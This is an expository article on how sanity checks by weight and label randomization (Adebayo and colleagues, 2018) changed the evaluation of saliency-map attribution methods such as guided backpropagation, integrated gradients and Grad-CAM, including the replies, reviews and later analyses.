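# How randomization checks on saliency maps changed the evaluation of explainable AI

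## Saliency maps and how they were judged before 2018

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output. For an image, the parts are pixels, and researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap in which brighter pixels supposedly mattered more. The methods that compute these maps from a trained model and an input, called attribution methods or saliency methods, are a popular branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) were surprised to find that some widely used methods produce nearly the same map after the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers.

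### From class scores to heatmaps

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns a number, the class score $S_c(x)$, for every class $c$ it can recognise: one for gazelle, one for fireboat, often a thousand in all. Its prediction is the class with the highest score:

$$\mathrm{class}(x)=\arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

A final step, the softmax, often converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Many attribution methods use the raw scores instead, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

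The network has many layers between the image and the scores. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time, each layer outputs feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where in the image a certain pattern appears.

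The gradient of a class score with respect to the input gives the rate at which the score would change if one pixel value increased slightly and the others stayed fixed, for every pixel value in the image. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all these rates in a single pass from the output back to the input. Simonyan and colleagues motivated the use of the gradient with a linear model. If the score were $w^\top x+b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a particular image, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. To create the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute gradient value across each pixel's three colour values and plotted it at the pixel's position.

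### The main attribution methods

The plain gradient map needs nothing more than this:

$$E_{\mathrm{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Such maps tend to look noisy, with bright specks scattered across the image. They can also miss a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the map assigns no importance to $x$, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

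Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel value it belongs to (the sign $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry):

$$E(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) justified multiplying the gradient by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that if black has the value 0, this method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier relies on the ball. The multiplication can also carry a sharp edge from the photograph into the map where the gradient has none.

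Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with the flat stretches by adding up slopes along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually a black image, and ends at the actual image:

$$E_{\mathrm{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the scores at the image and the baseline, a property called completeness.

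SmoothGrad averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$E_{\mathrm{SG}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(x+g_i),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $g_i$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $E$ can be any of the gradient-based maps. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the specks in gradient maps appear because the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to people. If so, the average gradient over nearby images is more meaningful than the gradient at a single image.

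Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, set negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the way back. If $z$ is the number that entered the ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the signal arriving from the layer above, the signal that travels on is

$$R'=\mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]\cdot R$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ordinary gradient applies only the first condition. The older "deconvnet" of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applies only the second. With the extra condition the result is no longer the true gradient of the score, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves noted.

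Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels and works with the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over each feature map to get a weight for it, then add up the weighted maps and keep the positive part:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

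$Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and appears as a soft blob over part of the picture.

Guided Grad-CAM, from the same authors, enlarges that blob to the size of the image and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map:

$$E_{\mathrm{GGC}}(x)=\mathrm{enlarge}(L^c)\odot E_{\mathrm{GBP}}(x)$$

Grad-CAM contributes the region and guided backpropagation the fine detail, such as the stripes of a tiger cat.

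### The case for a new method

Until 2018, the main evidence in a paper on a new attribution method was a grid of pictures, with the photograph on the left, the older methods' maps next to it, and then the new map, which was usually the sharpest or the most object-shaped. Springenberg and colleagues recommended guided backpropagation because of "a striking difference in image quality" and cleaner visualisations than the deconvnet gave, though the method was a by-product of a paper on network design, and they wanted to see what the higher layers had learned. Shrikumar and colleagues wrote that multiplying by the input substantially improves saliency maps, and supported this with a comparison figure. Even Sundararajan and colleagues, who distrusted empirical evaluation and built their method on axioms, printed integrated gradients beside gradient times input and invited the reader to notice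 which better reflected the distinctive features of the image.

Smilkov and colleagues were the most open about the procedure. They wrote that, because there was no ground truth, they would follow earlier work and judge the maps by eye, on two criteria. The first was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object of interest and not on the background. The second was discriminativity, which they tested on images with two objects, such as a monkey and a spoon, by checking whether the map for "monkey" concentrated on the monkey. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and found their maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They also chose the method's noise level, 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, by how the maps looked. Their advice on displaying maps shows how much the rendering affects a viewer's impression.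 Without a cap on the most extreme values, a map may come out almost entirely black. On photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, absolute values gave clearer pictures than signed ones.

Judging saliency maps by their visual coherence assumes that the classifier relies on the object. That may well be true most of the time, but checking it is part of the purpose of a saliency map.

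### Removing pixels, finding objects

Numerical tests did exist. The idea behind the first of them is that if a map has found the pixels that matter, destroying those pixels should hurt the score. Zeiler and Fergus had already covered up parts of images to see which parts a classifier needed. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) traces the use of the idea for grading heatmaps to "pixel flipping" on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by the heatmap, overwrote them with random values from the top of the ranking down, and recorded the class score $f$ after every step. The heatmap's grade is the average drop, which they called the area over the perturbation curve:

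$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares have been removed, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. They removed 100 squares, about 16 percent of the picture, from 5,040 images in each of three datasets, and ran the same procedure with the squares in random order as a control. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the output score backward through the layers while keeping the total constant, came first on all three datasets, and the deconvnet came closest to it. The plain gradient did worst, and on one dataset it scored below the random order. All five authors were among the six who had introduced LRP, so they had a stake in the result, though they argued that nothing in the test favours LRP by construction.

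Localization tests instead check whether the map highlights the labelled object. Simonyan and colleagues turned their gradient maps into bounding boxes and entered the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, with an error of 46.4 percent. The winner, which had trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9 percent. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of the Grad-CAM map and got the location of the top predicted class wrong in 56.5 percent of cases, compared with 61.1 percent for the plain gradient. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the "pointing game", which scores a method by how often the brightest point of its map lies on an object of the named class.

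Neither kind of test became a requirement for method papers. Two years after Samek and colleagues published theirs, Smilkov and colleagues still called quantitative evaluation "an unsolved problem" and did without it. Part of the reason is practical. Whoever runs the removal test has to choose the size of the squares and the filler, and running two of its configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation. Sundararajan and colleagues raised deeper objections to both kinds of test. An image with patches of random noise resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may drop because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the missing pixels mattered. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still describes these two causes as hard to disentangle. The problem with bounding boxes is that a classifier may use the leaf under a butterfly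 as evidence for the butterfly, and a map that correctly shows this scores lower. Samek and colleagues had made the same point when they warned that a heatmap is not a segmentation mask, or outline of the object.

Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from artifacts of the test itself, so they turned to axioms. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero score. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation violate it. This was a serious objection to guided backpropagation that did not depend on visual judgment, but a method may satisfy every axiom and still explain a particular network poorly.

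### Plausible and faithful

A saliency map is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. A map can be one without the other. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the snow and look like a mistake, while a neat outline of the animal would look convincing but be unfaithful. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces contours, produces such outlines without access to the classifier, and Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

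Saliency maps could not be checked against labelled answers, as most machine-learning outputs can, because nobody knew which pixels the network had used. Viewers instead judged a map by whether it highlighted what they thought should matter in the picture. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that grades eye disease, they marked the lesions visible to a human and confirmed that the attributions pointed to them. This result is reassuring, though a tool that highlights any dark spot on a retina would also pass the check. Smilkov and colleagues treated the specks in gradient maps as noise to be removed, even though they acknowledged that the specks might accurately reflect how the network decides.

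Shrikumar and colleagues partly avoided this problem in a small experiment on synthetic DNA. They generated sequences in which the class depended on whether two known patterns, GATA and CAGATG, appeared together, and trained a network to tell the classes apart. Gradient times input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. The experimenters knew what determined the label, not what the network had learned, but a network that performs well on this task can hardly ignore either pattern. Nobody had an equivalent test for photographs.

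Selvaraju and colleagues came closest to treating a map's faithfulness and its visual appeal separately. They defined faithfulness as the ability to explain accurately the function the model has learned, and measured it by comparing maps with the results of covering up patches of the image. Guided Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.261, Grad-CAM 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168. These are all low, since 1 is perfect agreement, and the measure shares the weaknesses of the removal test. Their study with 43 online workers is more informative. The workers saw a map made for one of two objects in a photograph and had to say which. They were right 44 percent of the time with guided backpropagation, which is worse than guessing, 53 percent with the deconvnet and 61 percent with Guided Grad-CAM. Yet Selvaraju and colleagues considered guided backpropagation more aesthetically pleasing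 than the deconvnet. So by 2016 there was published evidence that a more attractive map could carry less information about the class.

Other warnings came from outside the method papers. As Adebayo and colleagues recount, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed in 2016 that some backpropagation-based methods are poor at distinguishing between the neurons they are meant to explain. In 2017 Kindermans and colleagues, and separately Ghorbani and colleagues, showed that saliency maps can be manipulated.

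None of these tests changed the model to see whether the map would change too. In 2015, Samek and colleagues remarked in passing that a random classifier will provide random heatmaps. They came closest to checking this when they tracked a small network through training and found that the AOPC and the network's accuracy moved together. But the AOPC depends on the classifier's scores as well as the heatmap, so it could have risen even if the heatmaps had not changed.

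## The 2018 randomization results and the first replies

Adebayo and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed the model. Their approach followed the randomization test in statistics, in which a researcher compares a real result with the result of the same procedure on scrambled data. If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should produce a different map. If the two maps agree, what they show must come from something other than learning, such as the image itself.

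For a linear model, the plain gradient meets this requirement because the map consists of the model's weights. For a deep network, a saliency map is not guaranteed to meet it, especially when the method alters the backward pass or multiplies the gradient by the image.

### Overwriting the weights

The parameter randomization test compares a trained network's saliency maps before and after some or all of its weights are replaced with random numbers. The main network tested was Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier publicly available in pretrained form for Google's TensorFlow library. Its top five predictions include the correct class for 93.9 percent of test images.

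For a test called cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues worked through this network in 17 steps, from the layer that outputs the class scores down to the first convolution. At each step they replaced the filter weights, biases and normalization values of one more block with random draws from a truncated normal distribution, then recomputed the maps for the same photograph. After the first step, the network still detects all the patterns it learned, but it combines them into class scores at random. After the last step, nothing it learned remains. They got the same results with draws from a uniform distribution.

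They repeated the procedure on two small networks they trained themselves. One had two convolutional layers and reached 99.2 percent accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits, and the other, a fully connected network, reached 98.7 percent. They also ran the test on both designs with Fashion MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing.

A second version of the test randomizes one layer or block at a time and leaves the others as trained. This shows how much a map depends on a particular layer, which is hard to tell from cascading randomization because the changes accumulate from layer to layer.

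### How similar are two maps?

Comparing the maps only by eye would have repeated the habit under examination, so Adebayo and colleagues also calculated four measures of similarity. Two of them are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares their order. If $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ are the ranks of the pixels in maps $a$ and $b$, then

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(R(a),R(b))}{\sigma_{R(a)}\,\sigma_{R(b)}}$$

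A value of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order, 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Pixels with equal scores share the average of their ranks. One version of the measure keeps the signs of the scores, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks at the bottom. The other uses absolute values, so that pixel ranks at the top with those that count strongly in favour.

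A linear model with six input pixels is enough to show how much depends on this choice. Let the image be (0, 0, 0, 5, 4, 3), the trained weights (1, −2, 1, 2, −1, 1) and the random weights (−1, 1, 2, −1, 2, −2). Gradient times input then multiplies each pixel by its weight:

| | Pixels 1–3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, trained weights | 0 | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| Map, random weights | 0 | −5 | 8 | −6 |
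| Ranks by absolute value, trained | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ranks by absolute value, random | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Ranks with signs, trained | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Ranks with signs, random | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

With absolute values, the correlation is 12.5/15.5, or about 0.81, which suggests that the map hardly depends on the weights. With signs, it is −14.5/15.5, or about −0.94, because every nonzero pixel has changed sign. The same two maps therefore fail the test with absolute values and pass it with signs. In an image with thousands of pixels, random weights preserve about as many signs as they flip, so the signed correlation is usually near zero rather than −1.

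The other two measures come from image processing, and Adebayo and colleagues applied them only to the ImageNet maps. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window, here 5 pixels wide, over both maps and compares the average brightness $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

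The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The last measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, counts how often brightness changes in each direction within a cell, and correlates the two maps' counts. Both measures depend more on outlines and texture than on any single pixel's score.

To learn how unrelated maps score, the team compared real saliency maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise, and noise with noise. Nearly all the scores were within 0.005 of zero, and the highest was 0.078. The team set no threshold for passing and required only that a method's maps differ "substantially".

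### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights in the upper layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the original version of the paper, their maps did not change on any network or dataset, no matter how much of the network was randomized, and they barely changed when single layers were randomized separately. Part of this result came from a coding error, which the team corrected two years later.

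Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had their weights randomized. The absolute-value correlation, SSIM and HOG also indicated that the maps had stayed similar, but the signed correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3, the signed curves of these two methods coincide with that of the plain gradient, which passed. Adebayo and colleagues did not label either method a pass or a failure. They concluded that a viewer cannot tell from such a map whether it belongs to a trained network or to one with very different weights.

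Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear-cut than the summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps were among those that changed least, along with those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM sets large areas to zero, and the SSIM formula gives a perfect score of 1 to any window that is zero in both maps.

In a medical example in the appendix, the team trained a related network, Inception v4, on X-rays from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. They called the guided backpropagation map from the trained network and the one from a fully random network "virtually indistinguishable". This would alarm a radiologist who relied on such maps, but I would not put much weight on it, because the later correction affects exactly this case, guided backpropagation on a network with no learned weights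 left.

### Training on shuffled labels

The label randomization test randomizes the training labels instead of the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labeled 7, and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Earlier research had shown that deep networks can do this by memorizing individual images. Such networks do no better than guessing on new images. The team then computed saliency maps of the same test images for these networks and for networks trained on the true labels.

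If a saliency map stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned labels, the map does not depend on the relationship between images and labels. For example, if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and a model trained on them produced the same explanations as before, those explanations did not depend on what links a scan to its diagnosis.

The test covered only the small networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the strokes of a 0. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, mainly the signs changed, and the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst judging by eye alone could conceivably mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

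This test is harder to interpret than the first, because a network that has memorized its training images has still learned something about them. An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. In that case, a faithful map could look much the same for both networks. The reviewer still expected some difference, but after reading the team's response still thought that a thorough discussion of the point was missing.

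### Where the surviving picture comes from

The structure in gradient-times-input maps probably comes from the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by two unrelated random vectors, $u$ and $v$, in place of gradients. They found that $x\odot u$ and $x\odot v$ were similar even when $u$ and $v$ differed drastically. Since the gradients of deep networks tend to look like noise, multiplying them by the image may produce little more than the image.

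Linear models show the same thing in miniature. With random weights, the plain gradient is white noise, while integrated gradients with a black baseline gives $x\odot w$, a noisy copy of the picture. (The paper's derivation has a stray factor of one half here, which does not affect the argument.)

Convolution can also put edges into a map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

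$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch, all nine values of $a$ are equal, so every pixel gets the same score, either zero or the sum of the filter's weights. The scores vary only where active and inactive positions meet, which tends to happen at edges. This explains how edges can appear in the map of an untrained network. It does not explain why guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, since the formula describes the plain gradient. For that, Adebayo and colleagues pointed to a theoretical analysis from the same year by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly reconstruct the input image. Nie and colleagues had reached a similar result about random weights by a different route.

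In the paper's comparison with an edge detector, guided backpropagation and its variants were the closest matches by SSIM, and they also changed least under randomization. Multiplying a photograph by its detected edges also produced similar pictures. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomization tests. Image classifiers do process edges, as one reviewer noted, so a faithful map may well contain them. Another reviewer found the resemblance only partial and thought the differences might reflect the model. A third made a similar objection to the one-filter network, which is more or less an edge detector, so a map that shows edges may be accurate.

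### The workshop paper and the reply

A shorter version of the study, with a broader claim, had appeared earlier in 2018 at a workshop of ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) presented the parameter test in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, where a local explanation is an explanation of a single prediction. They compared maps for 200 test images per dataset and concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks.

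They suspected that the architecture was responsible. Suppose a network computes $f(g(x;\gamma);\theta)$, where $g$ is the lower layers and $f$ the upper ones. They conjectured that the explanations depend mostly on $g$, and that convolutional layers extract a good deal of structure from an image even with random weights. They cited an experiment by Alain and Bengio in which features from an untrained convolutional network were enough to classify MNIST digits with only 2 percent error.

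In June, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note About* that two choices in the analysis had produced the result. They worked at Google, like the team they were answering, and were defending their own method, integrated gradients.

One of the choices was to ignore the signs. The other was to count pixels whose score is zero by construction. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network does. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. In the absolute-value ranking, all of them share the bottom place in both maps, and this alone pushes the correlation up. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the others are in unrelated order, the correlation in a large image is about

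$$\rho\approx\frac{3p}{1+p+p^2}$$

This comes to 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 percent are, so two unrelated networks would appear to agree almost perfectly. The first figure is in line with a simulation in which Sundararajan and Taly got more than 0.8. The three black pixels in the six-pixel example also inflate its absolute-value correlation, which falls from 0.81 to −0.5 without them.

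On 50 MNIST images, Sundararajan and Taly found that the absolute-value correlation fell from nearly 1.0 to about 0.4 when they left out the black pixels. It could hardly fall further because both maps are still multiplied by the image, so brighter pixels tend to get larger scores whatever the gradient is. Multiplying the images by pure noise gave a correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs and included all the pixels, the correlation fell to 0.0.

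They made the same argument about the pictures. When positive and negative scores were shown separately, parts of an 8 switched sign as the network's weights were randomized, and whole strokes broke into fragments. The scores' total also shrank towards zero, as completeness requires when the class score collapses, but the usual rescaling of heatmaps hides this.

The reply is convincing about the correlations but less convincing about what people see. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that attribution methods are trustworthy, and they examined only integrated gradients on MNIST. They also agreed that viewers look at the picture, not the numbers, and that careless displays lose information. The critics had some reason to use absolute-value heatmaps, since Smilkov and colleagues had found them clearer for ImageNet photographs.

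Adebayo and colleagues incorporated much of this criticism into the full paper. They reported the rank correlation with and without signs, and added SSIM, HOG, Fashion MNIST and the label test. They acknowledged that the input persists especially strongly on MNIST, where the background is zero, but they saw similar effects on Fashion MNIST. They did not adopt the correlation over nonzero pixels only. They replaced the sweeping claim about local explanations with separate findings for each method, and made the mismatch between the signed numbers and the pictures, which Sundararajan and Taly had raised as an objection, one of their main results.

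### What the reviewers saw

The conference published the three reviews of Adebayo and colleagues' paper. All three reviewers considered the tests sound in principle, but one rated the paper marginally below acceptance because it lacked measurements that were easy to obtain and a real discussion of the results. Another raised their rating to 8 after the team added more methods and some ImageNet results.

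The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 wrote that the test "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones", and that optimizing for it would not take the field much further. This follows from how the test works, since a procedure that draws new random dots each time would produce a different map for every network and pass easily. The reviewer nevertheless suggested naming the test so that other papers could cite it and optimize for it.

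Another reviewer wanted a summary of the methods the team would recommend. The published paper states which methods passed and which failed, but does not recommend any.

The most consequential remarks concerned the code. The reviewer who scored the paper 7 noticed that it described guided backpropagation incorrectly and asked whether the implementation was right. The Guided Grad-CAM maps also looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps, which should be impossible because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one figure, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner a weight of zero, yet that corner was not zero in the Guided Grad-CAM map.

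The paper appeared with the guided backpropagation result unchanged. A year later, a footnote in *When Explanations Lie* (2019), a study of methods that modify backpropagation, confirmed a bug in the implementation that had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical for early layers. The reviewer had described a slightly different symptom in the same two methods.

Adebayo and colleagues revised the paper in November 2020 to correct its statement that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to randomization, as they explain in an erratum in their code repository. The method's map becomes distorted when the lower layers are randomized. However, the method remains insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, and even the map of a fully randomized network still closely resembles the input image. The team considered their overall findings unchanged.

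That seems fair for the main practical conclusion. The higher layers turn general visual patterns into scores for particular classes, and a map that ignores them can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another. But the claim that the map does not depend on the model at all was wrong. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) repeated the check on a different network and reported the narrower finding that guided backpropagation is invariant to higher-layer weights.

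### Grounds for rejection

Adebayo and colleagues made a formal claim about invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave an explanation unchanged. Every method has some, but if a method does not respond to a change that a task requires it to reflect, that is a reason to reject it for that task. Their examples of such tasks were debugging a model, finding outliers in the data and explaining the relationship a model has learned between inputs and outputs. A method that ignores the weights might still reveal something about the architecture, and they allowed its use where that is enough.

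The abstract states more bluntly that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". One reviewer had asked the team to tone down such wording and refer to the model's parameters instead. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued that the choice of tasks had confounded the experiments, which therefore did not fully support the conclusions. Adebayo and colleagues are more modest in their closing paragraph, where they offer the tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation of new methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

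## Which attribution methods were dropped, kept and recommended after 2018

Guided backpropagation was the hardest method to defend after 2018, because researchers had both shown its failure experimentally and explained it mathematically. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that on an untrained convolutional network the method approximately reconstructs the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

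### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

The simplest version of the proof uses one layer of random filters, a ReLU and an output layer with random weights. At a patch $y$ of the image, the ReLU lets a filter $w$ through only if $w^\top y>0$, which means that the filter points to the same side as the patch. Each surviving filter looks like noise, but their average points in the direction of the patch itself:

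$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^\top y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights.

The plain gradient multiplies each surviving filter by its output weight. About half of these weights are negative, so the filters cancel out and leave noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights to zero, so the remaining filters add up to form the image. This is easy with small filters, and on the order of a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

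The deconvnet produces noise on this simple network because it doesn't take into account which filters the ReLU let through. But many image classifiers also have max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. That value usually comes from a filter the ReLU let through, so on these networks the deconvnet redraws the image too, with some added texture.

After training, a network's first layer responds mostly to edges and blocks flat patches. Later layers block more, so the map becomes a partial copy of the image, and the class still hardly affects it. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier, and left the fully connected layers random. The guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as on the fully trained network. This experiment is very similar to the parameter randomization test of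 Adebayo and colleagues, and the two groups seem to have arrived at the idea independently.

### The same failure in other methods

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf say *When Explanations Lie* began when an anonymous reviewer of an earlier paper encouraged them to report the randomization test. They examined eight methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rule: guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, RectGrad, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, PatternAttribution and DeepLIFT. On 200 ImageNet photographs and two standard networks, only DeepLIFT's maps depended properly on the later layers.

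Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one version of LRP pass only positive contributions back through the network, so each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector.

A small example shows how fast this happens. Let every layer multiply by the same matrix $Z$:

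$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z^3=\begin{pmatrix}14&13\\13&14\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the relevance scores start as (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". The two vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. After one layer they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the similarity is 0.8. After three layers they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), and the similarity is 0.997. Software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, so the heatmaps for cat and dog now look almost identical. If the top right entry of $Z$ were −1, the two vectors would stay at right angles through any number of layers.

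Real networks behaved much like the example. For one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because its positive and negative contributions can influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's scores converged too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. Guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and RectGrad fail for a different reason, which Nie and colleagues had described.

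Whether LRP fails therefore depends on the rule it uses. With its basic rule, which keeps negative contributions, LRP equals gradient times input on ReLU networks and does not converge. A common compromise uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that keeps only positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomization changed its maps, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or darker while the details inside them stayed the same.

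Sixt and colleagues acknowledged that this failure may not matter much in some applications. A brain scan of an Alzheimer's patient contains no second object competing with the diagnosis, and small local features may be enough to explain the prediction. They thought the failure had gone unnoticed partly because the usual test images also show only one object.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, partially defend guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP with the positive rule and deep Taylor decomposition. They show that all four methods discard negative terms during the backward pass, which pulls the map towards the input image. In their view, such a map shows the input information the network used, not a score for each pixel. They point out that these methods do well in pixel-removal tests and have helped to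 detect spurious correlations. Their reading may justify using the maps to see what information passes through the network, but not to find out why the network answered "cat" and not "dog".

### Advice and use

Teaching material presented the 2018 results as a list of methods that passed or failed. Christoph Molnar's chapter *Saliency Maps*, in the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, names the two that passed and the two that failed. It lists integrated gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad among the methods tested but does not say whether they passed.

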